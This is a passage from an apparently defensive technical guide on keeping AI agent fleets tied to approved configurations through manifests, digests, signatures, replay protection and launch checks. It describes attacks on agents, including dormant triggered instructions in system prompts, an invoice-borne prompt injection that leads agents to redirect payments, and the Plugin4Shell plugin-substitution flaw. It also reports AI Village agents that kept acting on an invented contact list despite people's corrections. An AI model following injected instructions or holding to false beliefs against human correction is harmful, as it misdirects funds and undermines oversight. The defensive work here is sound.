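A company can limit the harm from a bad template by giving each new version to a few agents before the rest, which is called staged release. It can measure the benefit in instance-hours, the number of affected agents multiplied by the hours each one runs. If a harmful update reaches all 200 invoice agents at once and the company detects it after six hours, the exposure is 200 × 6 = 1,200 instance-hours. If only ten agents receive it first and detection still takes six hours, the exposure is 10 × 6 = 60 instance-hours.

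This twentyfold improvement assumes that detection takes six hours in both cases. That is reasonable if the company compares every agent's configuration on a fixed schedule, but less so if it relies on suppliers to complain about missing payments, because ten agents handle only a twentieth of the invoices. If the company detects the problem only after a certain number of bad payments, ten agents could take 120 hours to make as many as the whole fleet makes in six, and the exposure would again be 1,200 instance-hours. The company would probably have released the update to the whole fleet long before then. So the first ten agents need closer checking than the fleet normally gets, for example by having a person review every payment they make.

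A change that lies dormant can pass even a careful trial. An attacker might add an instruction to the system prompt that applies only from the first of next month, or only to invoices above €40,000. The ten trial agents make every payment correctly for a day, so the company releases the version to the other 190. The instruction later takes effect in all 200 agents. If detection then takes six hours, the company has 1,200 instance-hours of harmful operation, the same as it would have had without a trial.

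Lengthening the trial helps only if the trigger occurs during it, and an attacker who knows the release schedule can choose a later date. Comparing the new version with the approved text works better because the added instruction is in the template from the first day, even before it takes effect. But if the approver overlooked the instruction, the approved text also contains it, and the comparison finds nothing.

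Staging is also harder when every agent reads a shared source live. A company can hold back copies and updates from most of its fleet, but an edit to that source reaches every agent at once. With Entra, an administrator could work around this by granting a new permission directly to ten agent identities, then moving it to the blueprint after the trial. Microsoft applies a direct grant only to the identity that receives it. An attacker who steals a blueprint credential bypasses the stages, because they can use it for any agent immediately.

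### Harmful instructions that agents pass to one another

Harmful instructions can also spread through a fleet when nobody has altered the template. Suppose one agent reads a supplier's invoice containing a hidden instruction, which leads it to write in the fleet's shared notes that the supplier has changed banks. Other agents read the note and send their payments to the new account. Prompt injection does not change the agents' configuration, so comparing them with the template finds no difference.

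Reid and colleagues describe an incident that shows how persistent such a false belief can become, even without an attacker. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in a public experiment called the AI Village. One of them, running OpenAI's o3 model, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file named after the list, which the agents then took as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread even though the agents used models from different companies.

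The pattern of affected agents can help an investigator tell whether a problem spread through a tampered template or a harmful message. A tampered template can affect agents that have never exchanged a message, as long as they were all created from it. A harmful message spreads through contact, so it may miss invoice agents that never read the shared notes and reach agents with different templates, including another company's agents. The pattern is less useful when every agent in a fleet reads the same notes, because either cause can then affect all of them.

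The repair is different too. If the invoice company replaced all 200 agents with fresh copies of the approved template, the new agents would read the same note and make the same payments. The company has to find and remove the note, along with any copies that agents have saved in their memory or passed on.

To make such spread less likely, Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange information in forms with fixed fields instead of free text, and that shared files record who created them and on what evidence. A form with fields for the supplier, invoice number and amount leaves little room for an instruction. The form would still accept a wrong account number, so a change of bank details needs confirmation from outside the fleet, such as a phone call to the supplier.

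A message can lead to template tampering if agent 12 can save the false bank details in the invoice template's instructions. New agents would then start with those details even without access to the shared notes, but a comparison with the approved template would reveal the change.

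## Recording the approved configuration exactly

To compare an agent with its approved template, a company needs an exact record of what it approved, which engineers call a manifest. The manifest lists every component of the template with its exact approved version or digest. To build one, the company finds every component that can change how its agents behave, replaces movable names with pins, writes the result in one standard form and computes digests from it.

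### Finding every component

The eight parts of the invoice template are a good start, but components that matter only when something goes wrong are easy to forget. Kovi (2026), in *Supply Chain Security for Tools and Prompts*, gives an invented example of an agent that answers questions about revenue. Someone edits its routing rules so that it bypasses the company's data controls and queries the database directly whenever the layer of approved definitions times out. The invoice agents also need a rule for when the purchase-order system is down. If the manifest omits that rule, someone could change "hold the invoice" to "pay the invoice" without altering any recorded digest.

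Kovi's checklist includes fallback rules and the settings that control which documents an agent can search. It also gives each item a risk level and an owner, so whoever finds a mismatch knows whom to call.

The manifest should list every file in each skill and plugin. *Your AI Agent's Plugins Are Not Verified. Seal Fixes That* proposes a format that does this, and a program using it would also flag added or removed files.

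Tools can be hard to find automatically. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 85.2% of the applications it examined list their MCP servers in a JSON, YAML or TOML settings file. But the file has no standard name, so an inventory program cannot find it by name.

Some servers don't appear in any such file. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes Glow Labs' research on sessions where coding agents installed or suggested outdated servers. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package name from the model's training data. Glow Labs looked only at such sessions, so the figure doesn't show how often agents do this overall. A manifest compiled from a project's dependency files would miss these servers, so the invoice company should also start a test agent, capture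 its first request to the model and list the programs it launches.

### Pinning the packages underneath

Many agent setups still use movable names. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 1,063 coding-agent setups that configured MCP servers and found that 260 (24.5%) included at least one package without a fixed version. Someone can also undo a pin later. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Uses Supply-Chain-Verified Blueprint Artifacts for Secure Setup?* (2026) describes an automatic test in its NemoClaw software that rejects any edit replacing a digest with a movable tag.

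Pinning a program does not necessarily pin the other packages it uses. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes a November 2026 study in which the network security company Corelight found this problem in its own lab. AI assistants on one administrator's workstation used MCP servers to reach 11 management systems, including the firewall, and made more than 1,600 connections in a week. The configuration pinned each server to an exact release or commit (a saved state of the source code).

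One server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had touched its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library for login tokens and the MCP development kit.

The changes came from the launcher, uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages. The server's project had a lockfile, which lists the exact version and digest of every package needed, but uvx skipped it and used the looser list of declared dependencies, so it chose about 60 packages afresh from PyPI each time it rebuilt the server's environment. Most launches reused a saved environment. But Corelight found 19 saved builds of the same release and commit, about one every couple of days, for a server that the assistant started 162 times in a week. A hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours, so frequent rebuilding raises the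 chance of downloading one. The account mentions no malicious package among the 23, so this is a case of drift.

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or build. The 35 were not a random sample, so the proportion elsewhere could be quite different.

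To test a remedy, Corelight froze five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lockfile with digests, launched it directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks they started 457 times, and every time the installed packages matched the list from installation day. This is good evidence that freezing stops routine drift, which makes sense because a server that starts directly from installed files doesn't need to download new packages. It is weaker evidence about tampering, because an attacker who edited an installed file without changing the package's version could have passed a comparison of package lists. A manifest should therefore also record digests of the files.

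A change in these underlying packages can alter what the model reads. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers reinstalled four servers at their recorded versions, and three tools began to respond differently. All the changed responses were error messages from a library whose version nobody had pinned. Even this small change could affect an agent's behavior, because an agent may decide what to do next based on an error message.

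### Keeping pins up to date

Frozen packages become outdated. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than those uvx would have fetched that day, and some were important for security. James Lagermann, who found the drift, runs a nightly vulnerability review of the servers he maintains, and affected servers get updates the next morning. For other servers, he recommends following the maintainers' advice.

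New releases carry a risk too, so some companies wait before adopting them. In IT Brew's *Developer tips*, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian recommends waiting 24 to 72 hours, by which time registries have removed most malicious releases. That wait would probably have protected a company from the malicious PyPI packages in the Paperclip campaign, but not from the hostile skills, which stayed available much longer. Companies should install urgent security fixes without waiting.

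Some components will never receive a fix. Glow Labs reported that a flaw in an outdated browser-control server lets a prompt injection run any command on the machine. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and no longer maintained it. A company that has pinned such a server needs to replace it.

Renewing a pin changes the template, which then needs a new manifest and approval. The old manifest helps with renewal, because the company can look up every package on it in a database of known vulnerabilities.

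### Writing equal configurations the same way

Two files can describe the same configuration and still have different digests. For example, `{"limit": 8000, "currency": "EUR"}` and `{"currency": "EUR", "limit": 8000}` mean the same to most programs, but their bytes differ. To avoid false alarms, the company converts each configuration to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before computing the digest.

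*Faramesh* (2026) describes a procedure for recording actions that agents propose, which would also work for templates. A program checks the data against a schema (a description of the fields allowed), fills in default values, replaces equivalent terms with a standard one, puts the fields in a fixed order and hashes the result.

Filling in the defaults is especially useful for permissions, because a reviewer could easily overlook a missing line. If the canonical form spells out a default such as Anthropic's always_allow, the reviewer can see it and object.

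Different configurations also need different canonical forms. Suppose a program joins an agent's customer name and spending limit without a separator. The customer "Depot1" with a limit of 8000 and the customer "Depot" with a limit of 18000 would both become "Depot18000" and so have the same digest. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) prevents this by requiring that no two records share a canonical form. It also labels each record with its type, so nobody can pass off a receipt, for example, as a grant of permission.

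Standardising the configuration too much before hashing it can hide an attack. If a program removed invisible characters from the system prompt first, a copy with an instruction hidden in those characters would have the same digest as the approved prompt. The program should therefore hash the prompt exactly as the model receives it. It should also keep the tools in their original order, since the order may influence which tool the model chooses.

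### The digests of the invoice template

The table shows what a manifest for version 13 of the invoice template could contain. The digests are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| Component | What the manifest records | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider and one dated version | 7c1e09ab |
| System prompt | The full text, including "A person must approve payments above €8,000" | 4fa2d6b1 |
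| Tool definitions | The name, description and input fields of each tool, in order | 19d5c0f7 |
| Skills and plugins | Every file in version 4 of the tax-checking procedure | b36e8a42 |
| Permissions | "Always ask" for changes to bank details, and the rule for permitted overrides | 5d70f1e9 |
| Credentials | The name and scope of the bank login, without the password | a8c4162d |
| Guardrail settings | Duplicate-payment check switched on | 02fb9e75 |
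| Software dependencies | The lockfile, with a version and digest for every package | d14a6f38 |

The company lists the eight digests in a fixed order and hashes the list. The result, 6b8fd203, is the root digest. It covers the entire template, so the finance director can approve version 13 by signing the root digest.

Suppose someone changes "must" to "may" in the prompt's sentence about approval. The prompt's digest becomes e90b37c8 and the root becomes c57e1a94, while the other seven digests stay the same, so the change must be in the prompt. To find the changed word, the company needs the approved text, so it should store the text as well as its digest.

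If a component has many files, a hash tree finds the change faster. A program hashes the component digests in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one root remains. For the invoice template, with H as the hash function and each name standing for that component's digest, this gives:

root = H( H( H(model, prompt), H(tools, skills) ), H( H(permissions, credentials), H(guardrails, dependencies) ) )

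This tree has 15 digests: eight for the components, four for the pairs, two for the halves and one for the root. Editing the prompt changes its own digest and the three above it. To find the edit, a program starts at the root and follows the digests that differ. In a library of 1,024 skill files, it would reach a single changed file in ten steps. The root of a tree differs from the digest of a simple list, so everyone who checks the template has to use the same method.

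With a tree, the company can also prove to an outsider that one component matches the approved configuration without revealing the others, such as the prompt. Suppose a bank wants to see the guardrail settings. The company sends the settings and three digests: the one for the dependencies, the combined one for permissions and credentials, and the one for the other half of the tree. The bank hashes the settings, combines the result with the three digests and checks that it gets the approved root.

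An outsider could guess a short component from its digest. If a digest covered only a spending limit in whole euros, anyone could hash every number up to 10,000 in a moment and see which one matched. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to each component before hashing it, and disclose that value only when it discloses the component.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a method that uses a zero-knowledge proof to show another party that a local configuration file has the recorded digest, without revealing any of the configuration's components. The proof alone doesn't show that the agent loaded that file, because a dishonest host could run the proof on the approved file and start the agent from a different one.

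### Allowing instances to differ

Some fields are supposed to vary across the 200 agents. Suppose the company pays invoices for several customers, and each agent has its own customer name and a spending limit above which a person must approve a payment. The company could include these fields in the digest, leave them out, or check them against a signed rule.

| Method | Approved values to keep | Result if someone sets agent 117's limit to €80,000 | Main drawback |
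|---|---|---|---|
| Hash everything | 200 root digests for each version | The check fails | Every new customer or limit needs a new approved digest |
| Leave the variable fields out | One root digest | The check passes | Nothing protects those fields |
| Hash the shared part and check the other fields against a signed rule | One root digest, which also covers the rule | The check fails | A wrong value that the rule allows will pass |

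The signed rule suits this fleet best. It could allow two overrides: a customer name from an approved list and a spending limit in whole euros from 0 to 8,000. The verifier would reject any other override. Anthropic's hosted agents permit an instance to start with a different system prompt, but that instance would fail the check. The rule is part of the permissions component, so loosening it would change the root.

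The list of names is necessary because a limit on length and characters would not be enough. For example, a rule that allowed up to 40 letters and spaces would allow "pay all invoices without approval".

The rule cannot catch every mistake. If a customer agreed to a limit of €2,000 but someone sets its agent's limit to €8,000, the check still passes. When such an error would be costly, someone should also sign the individual agent's values. Either way, the company should log those values alongside the root at every start, so an investigator can later see which settings agent 117 had.

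### Components that resist pinning

#### Hosted models

A company can record the dated name of a hosted model but cannot hash the model's files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that providers issue a signed certificate tying each model name to a fixed version of their service. The survey offers no software for this, and the company would still have to trust the provider. *VET Your Agent* (2025) suggests recording how an outsider can check each component. For a hosted model, the record could include the public key of a notary, an independent service that vouches for what the provider's server sent. Without such evidence, the company can only test the model's answers for signs of a change.

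#### Remote tools

A remote tool's code runs on someone else's server, but the agent receives the tool's definition, which the company can hash. The program mcpseal hashes every tool definition a server sends and, according to its developer, blocks any that differ from the pinned version. Such changes are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertise, two in five silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. The public registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so customers have to save their own copies.

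A matching definition does not prove that the code behind it is the same. A payment tool could keep its description while its operator changed where it sends the money. Comparing the tool's answers over time may reveal this, but some answers change for good reasons. Of the 59 tools that *ProbeID* tested, four had drifted after 24 hours, and three of those belonged to a weather service.

#### Retrieved documents

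How to record a document depends on whether it should change. The invoice company can store a fixed copy of the tax rules its agents consult and put its digest in the manifest. It cannot do this with purchase orders, because new ones arrive all day. For these, the manifest can specify which database the agents may read and who may write to it. Each agent can also log a digest of every order it reads, which would help an investigator work out whether someone had altered an order.

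#### Memory

The company can approve the memory a new agent starts with, and the survey's proposed manifest has an optional field for a digest of this initial memory. After that, the memory is supposed to change. *AgentDID* (2026) writes an agent's interaction history in a canonical form, so that the same history has the same digest on any machine. Two such digests can show that an agent's memory changed between Monday and Tuesday, but not whether the agent learned a supplier's new phone number or saved a false bank account, so someone has to examine the new entries.

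### What existing inventory formats can record

A company could write its manifest in a standard format for software inventories, which vulnerability scanners and customers can already read. Two widely used formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), which defines version 1.7, covers software, hardware, services and machine learning models, among other things. SPDX's AI profile records a model's architecture, training data, test results and dependencies. Both formats are much better at describing a model than what an agent is allowed to do with it.

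*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) compared three types of inventory on 16 kinds of information that a reviewer might want about an agent. Software inventories scored 1 out of 16, AI inventories 1.5 and machine learning inventories 2. All three scored zero for prompts, tool descriptions, permissions and memory. The researchers' own format scored 14, but they chose the 16 categories, so the zeros are more informative than that score.

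They also made 33 changes to descriptions of 13 real agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their comparison program identified all of them. The program compares only descriptions, so if someone gave a running agent a new tool without updating its description, the program would miss the change.

CycloneDX lets users add custom properties, which can fill some of the gaps. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, an unfinished draft, uses them for a finance agent's model and memory service and lists the agent's tools as components. But the example has no system prompt or digests, so a company that copied it could not detect the change from "must" to "may". The corresponding page, OWASP's *AgBOM with SPDX*, contains only a request for volunteers.

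*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records more detail in the same format. Its inventory, compatible with CycloneDX 1.6, lists each skill's content digest, declared permissions and exact dependencies. CycloneDX can evidently hold much of what a manifest needs. But without agreed fields, two companies might store the same prompt digest under different names, and neither company's software would find the other's entry.

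New versions may help. CycloneDX plans to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026, with a record of which tools an agent may call, where it needs human approval and what people have observed it doing. In January, SPDX (2026) published a test release of version 3.1 that adds services, hardware and operations, but the announcement doesn't mention agents. For now, the invoice company would do best to keep its own manifest as the approved record and export the packages and model to CycloneDX for scanning.

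Official guidance also leaves the hardest part to the company, which is finding components missing from a software inventory, such as the invoice agents' rule for when the purchase-order system is down. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 other organisations have raised the recommended minimum for an inventory from seven fields to 17, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. The new fields include digests and signatures, and the guidance applies to AI systems, but it creates no legal duty and has no test for missing components.

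## Signing the template and checking it at launch

The invoice company has a root digest for version 13 of its template. Signing the digest stops a contractor who can edit the template store, but only if he cannot produce a valid signature himself and a program checks the signature before any agent starts. So the company has to decide who may sign and make sure that no agent can start without the check.

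### Who approves and who signs

The person who proposes a change should not be one of its approvers. The right reviewers depend on the component. The finance director can judge a payment limit of €8,000 but probably not a lockfile of 69 packages, while an engineer can judge the lockfile but may not know which payments need a second look. But if they divide the template between them, an insider has to fool only the one who reads the part he changed. Both should therefore read the system prompt, the permissions and the scope of the credentials, where a small edit can do the most damage.

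Changes to pins are especially easy to approve without reading, because the reviewer sees only one string of characters replace another. daily.dev's *The Comforting Lie Of SHA Pinning* describes how an attacker can exploit this in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. The attacker copies a repository, adds malicious code to the copy and proposes a change that pins a commit from it, while keeping the original repository's name. GitHub accepts the pin because a repository and its copies share storage, and the change looks like a routine update. A pin still stops anyone from changing the code after approval, so the article's conclusion that pinning is arguably worse than using movable tags seems too strong. A review program should confirm that a new commit comes from the named repository and show the reviewer the code that changed.

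The signer also needs to compute the root digest on her own machine, from the text she has read. Otherwise, the contractor's laptop could show her one text and send her the digest of another, and she would sign the digest of a text she has not read.

#### Requiring two signatures

Suppose the company has three authorised signers, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of her key to an attacker, independently of the others. If one signature is enough, the attacker has about a 3% chance of being able to approve a template. If the launch program requires two of the three, the chance is:

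3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03%, a hundredth of the risk. Accepting any two of the three also makes absences less of a problem. If each signer is available on 90% of days, two particular signers are both available on 81% of days, but at least two of the three are available on 97%.

The calculation depends on the two signers being independent, and a company can easily lose that independence. One administrator may be able to reset both signers' logins, or the second signer may approve whatever the first has signed. Requiring two signatures also limits a dishonest signer, who needs a colleague's signature too, but only if the launch program enforces the requirement. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt despite xAI's review process, and the live service ran the new prompt.

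#### Where the keys are kept

Signing keys should be kept where the people and programs that edit the template cannot reach them. A common choice is a hardware device that signs data without releasing the private key. An attacker who takes over the signer's computer can still send signing requests to the device, so the device should require a physical touch or a PIN.

Keeping the signing key on the server that builds releases is convenient but much less secure. If the process that released the altered Amazon Q extension had also signed it automatically, the malicious version would have had a valid signature.

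The launch program needs the matching public keys. If they are in the template store, the contractor can replace the finance director's public key with his own and sign the altered template himself. The company should build the keys into the launch program and give control of that program to different people.

#### Approval and safety

A signature shows who approved a template but doesn't show that the template is safe, so a hidden instruction that both signers miss will pass every later check. Automated scanners help reviewers only a little, since the five that Holzbauer and colleagues compared rarely all flagged the same skills.

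### What the signing tools cover

A company can use several free tools and standards to produce and check signatures. They cover different things, and most predate agent templates, so the company has to work out which part of its problem each one solves.

| Tool | What the signature covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | Any file, tied to the signer's login | Whether the signer read the file |
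| OpenSSF Model Signing | Every file in a model's folder | Hosted models, whose files the customer never receives |
| in-toto | Each step from edit to release | Steps that the company did not list |
| The Update Framework (TUF) | Which releases are current | A bad release that the right people signed |
| Signed A2A Agent Card | An agent's public description of itself | The system prompt, the model and most settings |

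Sigstore lets the finance director sign without keeping a long-term key. Her computer creates a new key pair, she logs in with her work account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to her email address for about ten minutes. Her computer then signs the root digest, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key, so nobody can steal it later. A verifier checks that the certificate contains her address and that the log entry dates from those ten minutes. An attacker who takes over her work account can still sign as her.

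Model Signing comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that also hosts Sigstore. It computes a digest of every file in a model's folder and signs the list of digests, so a verifier can detect a changed, added or missing file. The invoice company cannot use it on a hosted model, but it could sign the folder that contains its prompt, skills and settings, because the method works on any set of files.

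The open standard in-toto covers the steps that produce a release. The company writes and signs a plan that lists the steps and who carries out each one. For example, an engineer edits the template, the finance director reviews it, a test program runs it and a server publishes it. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with digests of the step's input and output files. If someone alters the system prompt between review and publication, the files the server received will not match those the director reviewed. If the server signed the finished template after the alteration, that signature alone would not reveal the change.

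Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent describes itself to other agents in a short file called an Agent Card, which includes its name, address and skills. The agent's owner can sign the card so that nobody can change the address unnoticed. But the card doesn't contain the system prompt, so if the contractor rewrites the prompt of all 200 invoice agents, their signed cards will remain valid.

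#### How a public log exposes an unexpected signature

Sigstore's log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot change or delete one without leaving evidence. The log is a hash tree, like the one for the manifest, and the operator regularly signs its root. Anyone who has saved an earlier root can ask for proof that the current tree still contains everything in the earlier one. Proving that a particular signature is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 digests, because each step up the tree doubles the number of entries covered.

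Suppose an attacker takes over the finance director's account and signs a template that redirects payments. If the company's launch program accepts only signatures with proof that they were logged, the attacker has to log the signature under her address. A program that searches the log for her address every hour would then find a signature that matches no approved version and alert the company.

By that time some agents may have run the bad template for an hour, so the log shortens an attack but does not prevent it, and it is useless if nobody watches it. The operator could also show different people different versions of the log, so independent parties save its roots and compare them.

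The log is public, so anyone can see the director's email address and when she signs, but the template stays private. A company that objects to this can run its own log, provided someone outside the template team watches it.

### Stopping the replay of an old version

An old version's signature remains valid after the company replaces that version. Suppose version 11 of the invoice template contained a payment tool with a serious flaw, and version 12 removed the tool. An attacker who can write to the template store can restore version 11 without forging anything, because its digests still match its manifest and its signatures still verify. Engineers call this a replay or rollback attack.

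To prevent the reuse of older signed templates, the signed data has to include a version number, and the launch program has to remember the highest number it has accepted. Once it has started an agent from version 13, it rejects versions 11 and 12. The signed data should also include the template's name. Otherwise an attacker could use a validly signed template for refund agents to start the invoice fleet. *Signed Plugin Updates* (Dubey, 2026) describes a similar manifest for WordPress, a program for running websites. WordPress installs updates from outside suppliers without checking who made them. Before a release, Dubey's company signs a manifest containing the product, the version and a SHA-256 digest, and the customer's site checks it.

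A version counter works less well in a fleet that constantly creates new machines. A new machine has no record of version 13, so it would accept version 11. The company can keep the counter on a central server, but then an attacker who blocks access to that server can stop the fleet.

An expiry date helps with new machines. The company publishes a short signed statement that version 13 is current, with an expiry time 24 hours ahead, and a server renews it every hour. An attacker who saved the last statement about version 12 can use it for at most a day. If the renewal server fails, engineers have about 23 hours to repair it before new agents can no longer start. A longer validity period gives both the engineers and the attacker more time. Expiry also depends on the machine's clock, because a machine whose clock is a week behind will accept a statement that expired days ago.

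The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for secure software updates, combines both protections. People keep the most powerful keys offline and use them rarely, to approve releases and list the other keys. A key on a server signs the short-lived statements. Someone who steals the server's key can hide new releases, but they cannot approve their own release or make a machine that records its last accepted version go back to an older one.

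Sometimes the company will want an older version back, for example because version 13 makes agents reject valid invoices. It can sign the contents of version 12 again as version 14. It should not lower the counter, since that would let an attacker use an older signed version too.

### The launch check, step by step

Before agent 117 starts, a launch program that is separate from the template does the following:

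1. It fetches version 13 and its manifest into a folder that other programs cannot change.
2. It computes new digests from the files that the agent will load.
3. It compares these with the digests in the manifest, including the root, 6b8fd203.
4. It verifies that two authorised people signed the root, that the template's name and version are right, and that the statement of the current version has not expired.
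5. It starts the agent if everything matches, and otherwise refuses and reports which component differed.

Some programs verify the signature before they compute any digests, which saves work when the signature is bad. Either order is safe as long as nothing from the template runs until every check has passed. Molecule AI's *molecule-sdk-python/molecule_agent*, a small software kit for agents, follows this rule for plugins. After copying a plugin into place, it computes a digest over all the file names and contents. If the digest is wrong, it deletes the plugin before its setup program can run.

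An attacker who can edit the whole plugin could get past Molecule AI's check by replacing both the code and the expected digest. The digest is an optional field in the plugin's own settings file, which the check leaves out because a file cannot contain its own digest. A signed manifest kept outside the plugin would prevent this attack.

#### Covering every file the agent loads

The second step should cover installed packages, even though they differ from machine to machine and can cause false alarms. An example program on git.cynarski.dev creates a list of file digests so that a company can confirm, before using a plugin, that nobody has changed it since review. The program skips the folders where JavaScript and Python usually keep installed packages, but these folders contain code that the plugin runs. The company should check them against the lockfile.

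Software may also apply a pin to only some of a model's files. In June 2026, an advisory listed in GCVE's *CWE-345*, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, described this problem in vLLM, a program that many organisations use to run open models on their own machines. An operator could specify an exact revision of a model, and vLLM could still load code, weights or image-processing files from another revision. Because the settings would have looked correct, a launch program that read only the settings would have passed the model, while one that hashed the loaded files might have found the difference.

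Hashing a prompt and a few hundred skill files takes a fraction of a second. Hashing a self-hosted model takes longer. At one gigabyte per second, a 140-gigabyte model takes more than two minutes, which is a significant delay if the company starts agents all day. The company can instead check the model once and then keep it on storage that no agent can write to.

#### NemoClaw and the Agent Governance Toolkit

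NVIDIA's technical documentation for NemoClaw, its software for running agents in a restricted environment, describes a similar sequence. NemoClaw finds the blueprint, a versioned package of setup instructions, and checks that the version is compatible with the rest of the software. It then compares the blueprint's digest with the expected value before planning and creating the environment. An altered blueprint should therefore fail before any of its instructions run. How much this protects a company depends on who can change the expected value.

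The documentation for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source collection released in April 2026, describes a component that verifies a signature on each plugin's manifest. The toolkit can also compare its own policy code with a stored list of digests. This is useful because an attacker might disable the program that checks the template instead of changing the template itself. Before relying on the plugin signature, a company should find out whether the signed manifest includes digests of the plugin's code. If it contains only a name, a version and a list of permissions, the signature will still verify after someone replaces the code.

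### Refusing to start or keeping the service running

Refusing on any mismatch is the safest response to tampering, but most mismatches probably come from drift or a half-finished update. Let D be the cost of stopping the agents until someone has examined the mismatch, H the harm that a tampered template would do in that time, and p the probability that the mismatch is tampering. Refusing costs D, and continuing costs p × H on average, so refusing is cheaper when:

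p > D / H

If a day's delay costs the invoice company €5,000 in late fees and a tampered template could send €400,000 to a thief, the company should refuse to start a mismatched agent whenever the chance of tampering exceeds 1.25%. Few companies could be confident that fewer than one mismatch in 80 is an attack. If the agent only suggests meeting rooms, the company could reasonably start it, log the mismatch and investigate, because stopping it might annoy the whole office and a tampered copy may be able to do little harm.

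The company can also limit the disruption when the launch program refuses to start an agent. If 190 agents have already passed the check and ten new ones fail, the 190 can continue while an engineer looks into the ten. Or the program could start the ten without the bank login, so that they can prepare payments but not send them. It has to withhold the login rather than rely on an instruction not to pay, because a tampered prompt could override that instruction.

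If version 13 fails its launch check, starting the previous version is risky. An attacker could damage one file of version 13 so that the fleet falls back to a version with a known flaw. The launch program should use an older version only if the company has signed a current statement allowing it.

An attacker who can damage files can also stop a strict fleet. That is usually better than letting the attacker control the payments, but the company needs a way to recover. An emergency override should require two people, expire within hours and leave a record. Otherwise, staff under pressure may switch the check off and forget to turn it back on, like the engineer who disabled the duplicate-payment check.

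### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR Security reported a flaw it named Plugin4Shell in four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four let a plugin marketplace pin a plugin to one reviewed commit. The agents requested that commit but did not check that they had loaded it.

The flaw came from how Git, the program that manages the repositories, interprets names. A commit has a 40-character identifier computed from its contents. A branch is a movable name that a developer can point at any commit. Git allows a branch name to be identical to a commit's identifier, and AIR Security found that when a name could refer to either, Git uses the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore name a branch with the approved commit's identifier, point it at other code and make it the repository's default. The agent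 would load the attacker's code and report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI used a different sequence of Git commands, but an ambiguous name could cause it to load the wrong code in the same way.

Automatic updates carried the flaw to plugins that people had already installed. According to AIR Security, quoted in Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Claude Code and Codex updated plugins in the background by default and used the same faulty step each time. Suppose a reviewer approves a harmless new release and the marketplace changes its pin to that commit. If an attacker has prepared a branch with the matching name, the agents fetch the attacker's code when they update, without the user clicking anything.

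To address this flaw, the launch check has the agent use Git after loading the plugin to find which commit is in the folder, and the agent stops unless it matches the pinned commit. AIR Security says no marketplace could fix the flaw by itself, because the mistake happens on the user's machine.

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the four vendors in June. Their responses differed:

| Agent | Fix | Vendor's response |
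|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but its release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes includes a check of the loaded commit |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub replied that its own site blocks branch names that imitate commits |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program and recommends its newer agent, Antigravity |

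GitHub's reply is a good defence for plugins stored on GitHub. But according to the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it, AIR pointed out that Copilot also accepts repositories from other hosts. Some of these, including Bitbucket, allow such names. Help Net Security reports that Antigravity, which Google recommends, has no plugin pinning system of the sort this attack exploits, so a company that moves to it needs another way to keep plugins at the version it reviewed.

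The flaw in Copilot may still be unfixed. On 27 September, the technology site Digital Matters found no entry in Copilot's changelog for a check of the loaded commit, and no fix seems to have become public since. A month after Digital Matters looked, Trent (2026) used the flaw to argue in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that companies should treat coding agents as untrusted code.

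OpenAI's changelog entry is good evidence that the check was missing, since it doesn't depend on AIR's account. The scale is less clear. AIR's headline refers to millions of affected agents, but an attacker needed control of a plugin's repository and, for three of the four agents, a host that allows the misleading name. AIR demonstrated working attacks on all four agents, but this doesn't show whether criminals used the method.

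By 18 September nobody had assigned the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability, and none of the vendors had published an advisory. A company that looked up every package on its manifest in a vulnerability database would probably have found nothing, but it would still have caught the substitution if it had compared the loaded files with its own digests.

### The gap between checking and use

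Even a correct check applies only to the moment when it runs. Suppose the launch program hashes agent 117's system prompt at 9:00:00 and the agent opens the file at 9:00:05. Someone who replaces the file in those five seconds gets past the check. The launch program can close this gap by reading the file once, hashing what it read and giving the agent that copy, so that the agent never opens the file itself.

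Skills leave a longer gap between the check and use because agents often open skill files, like the setup guide in the Paperclip campaign, only when a task calls for them. The company should put every skill file on read-only storage before the check and keep it there for as long as the agent runs. Automatic updates defeat this arrangement, so the company should turn them off and deliver new versions as new templates.

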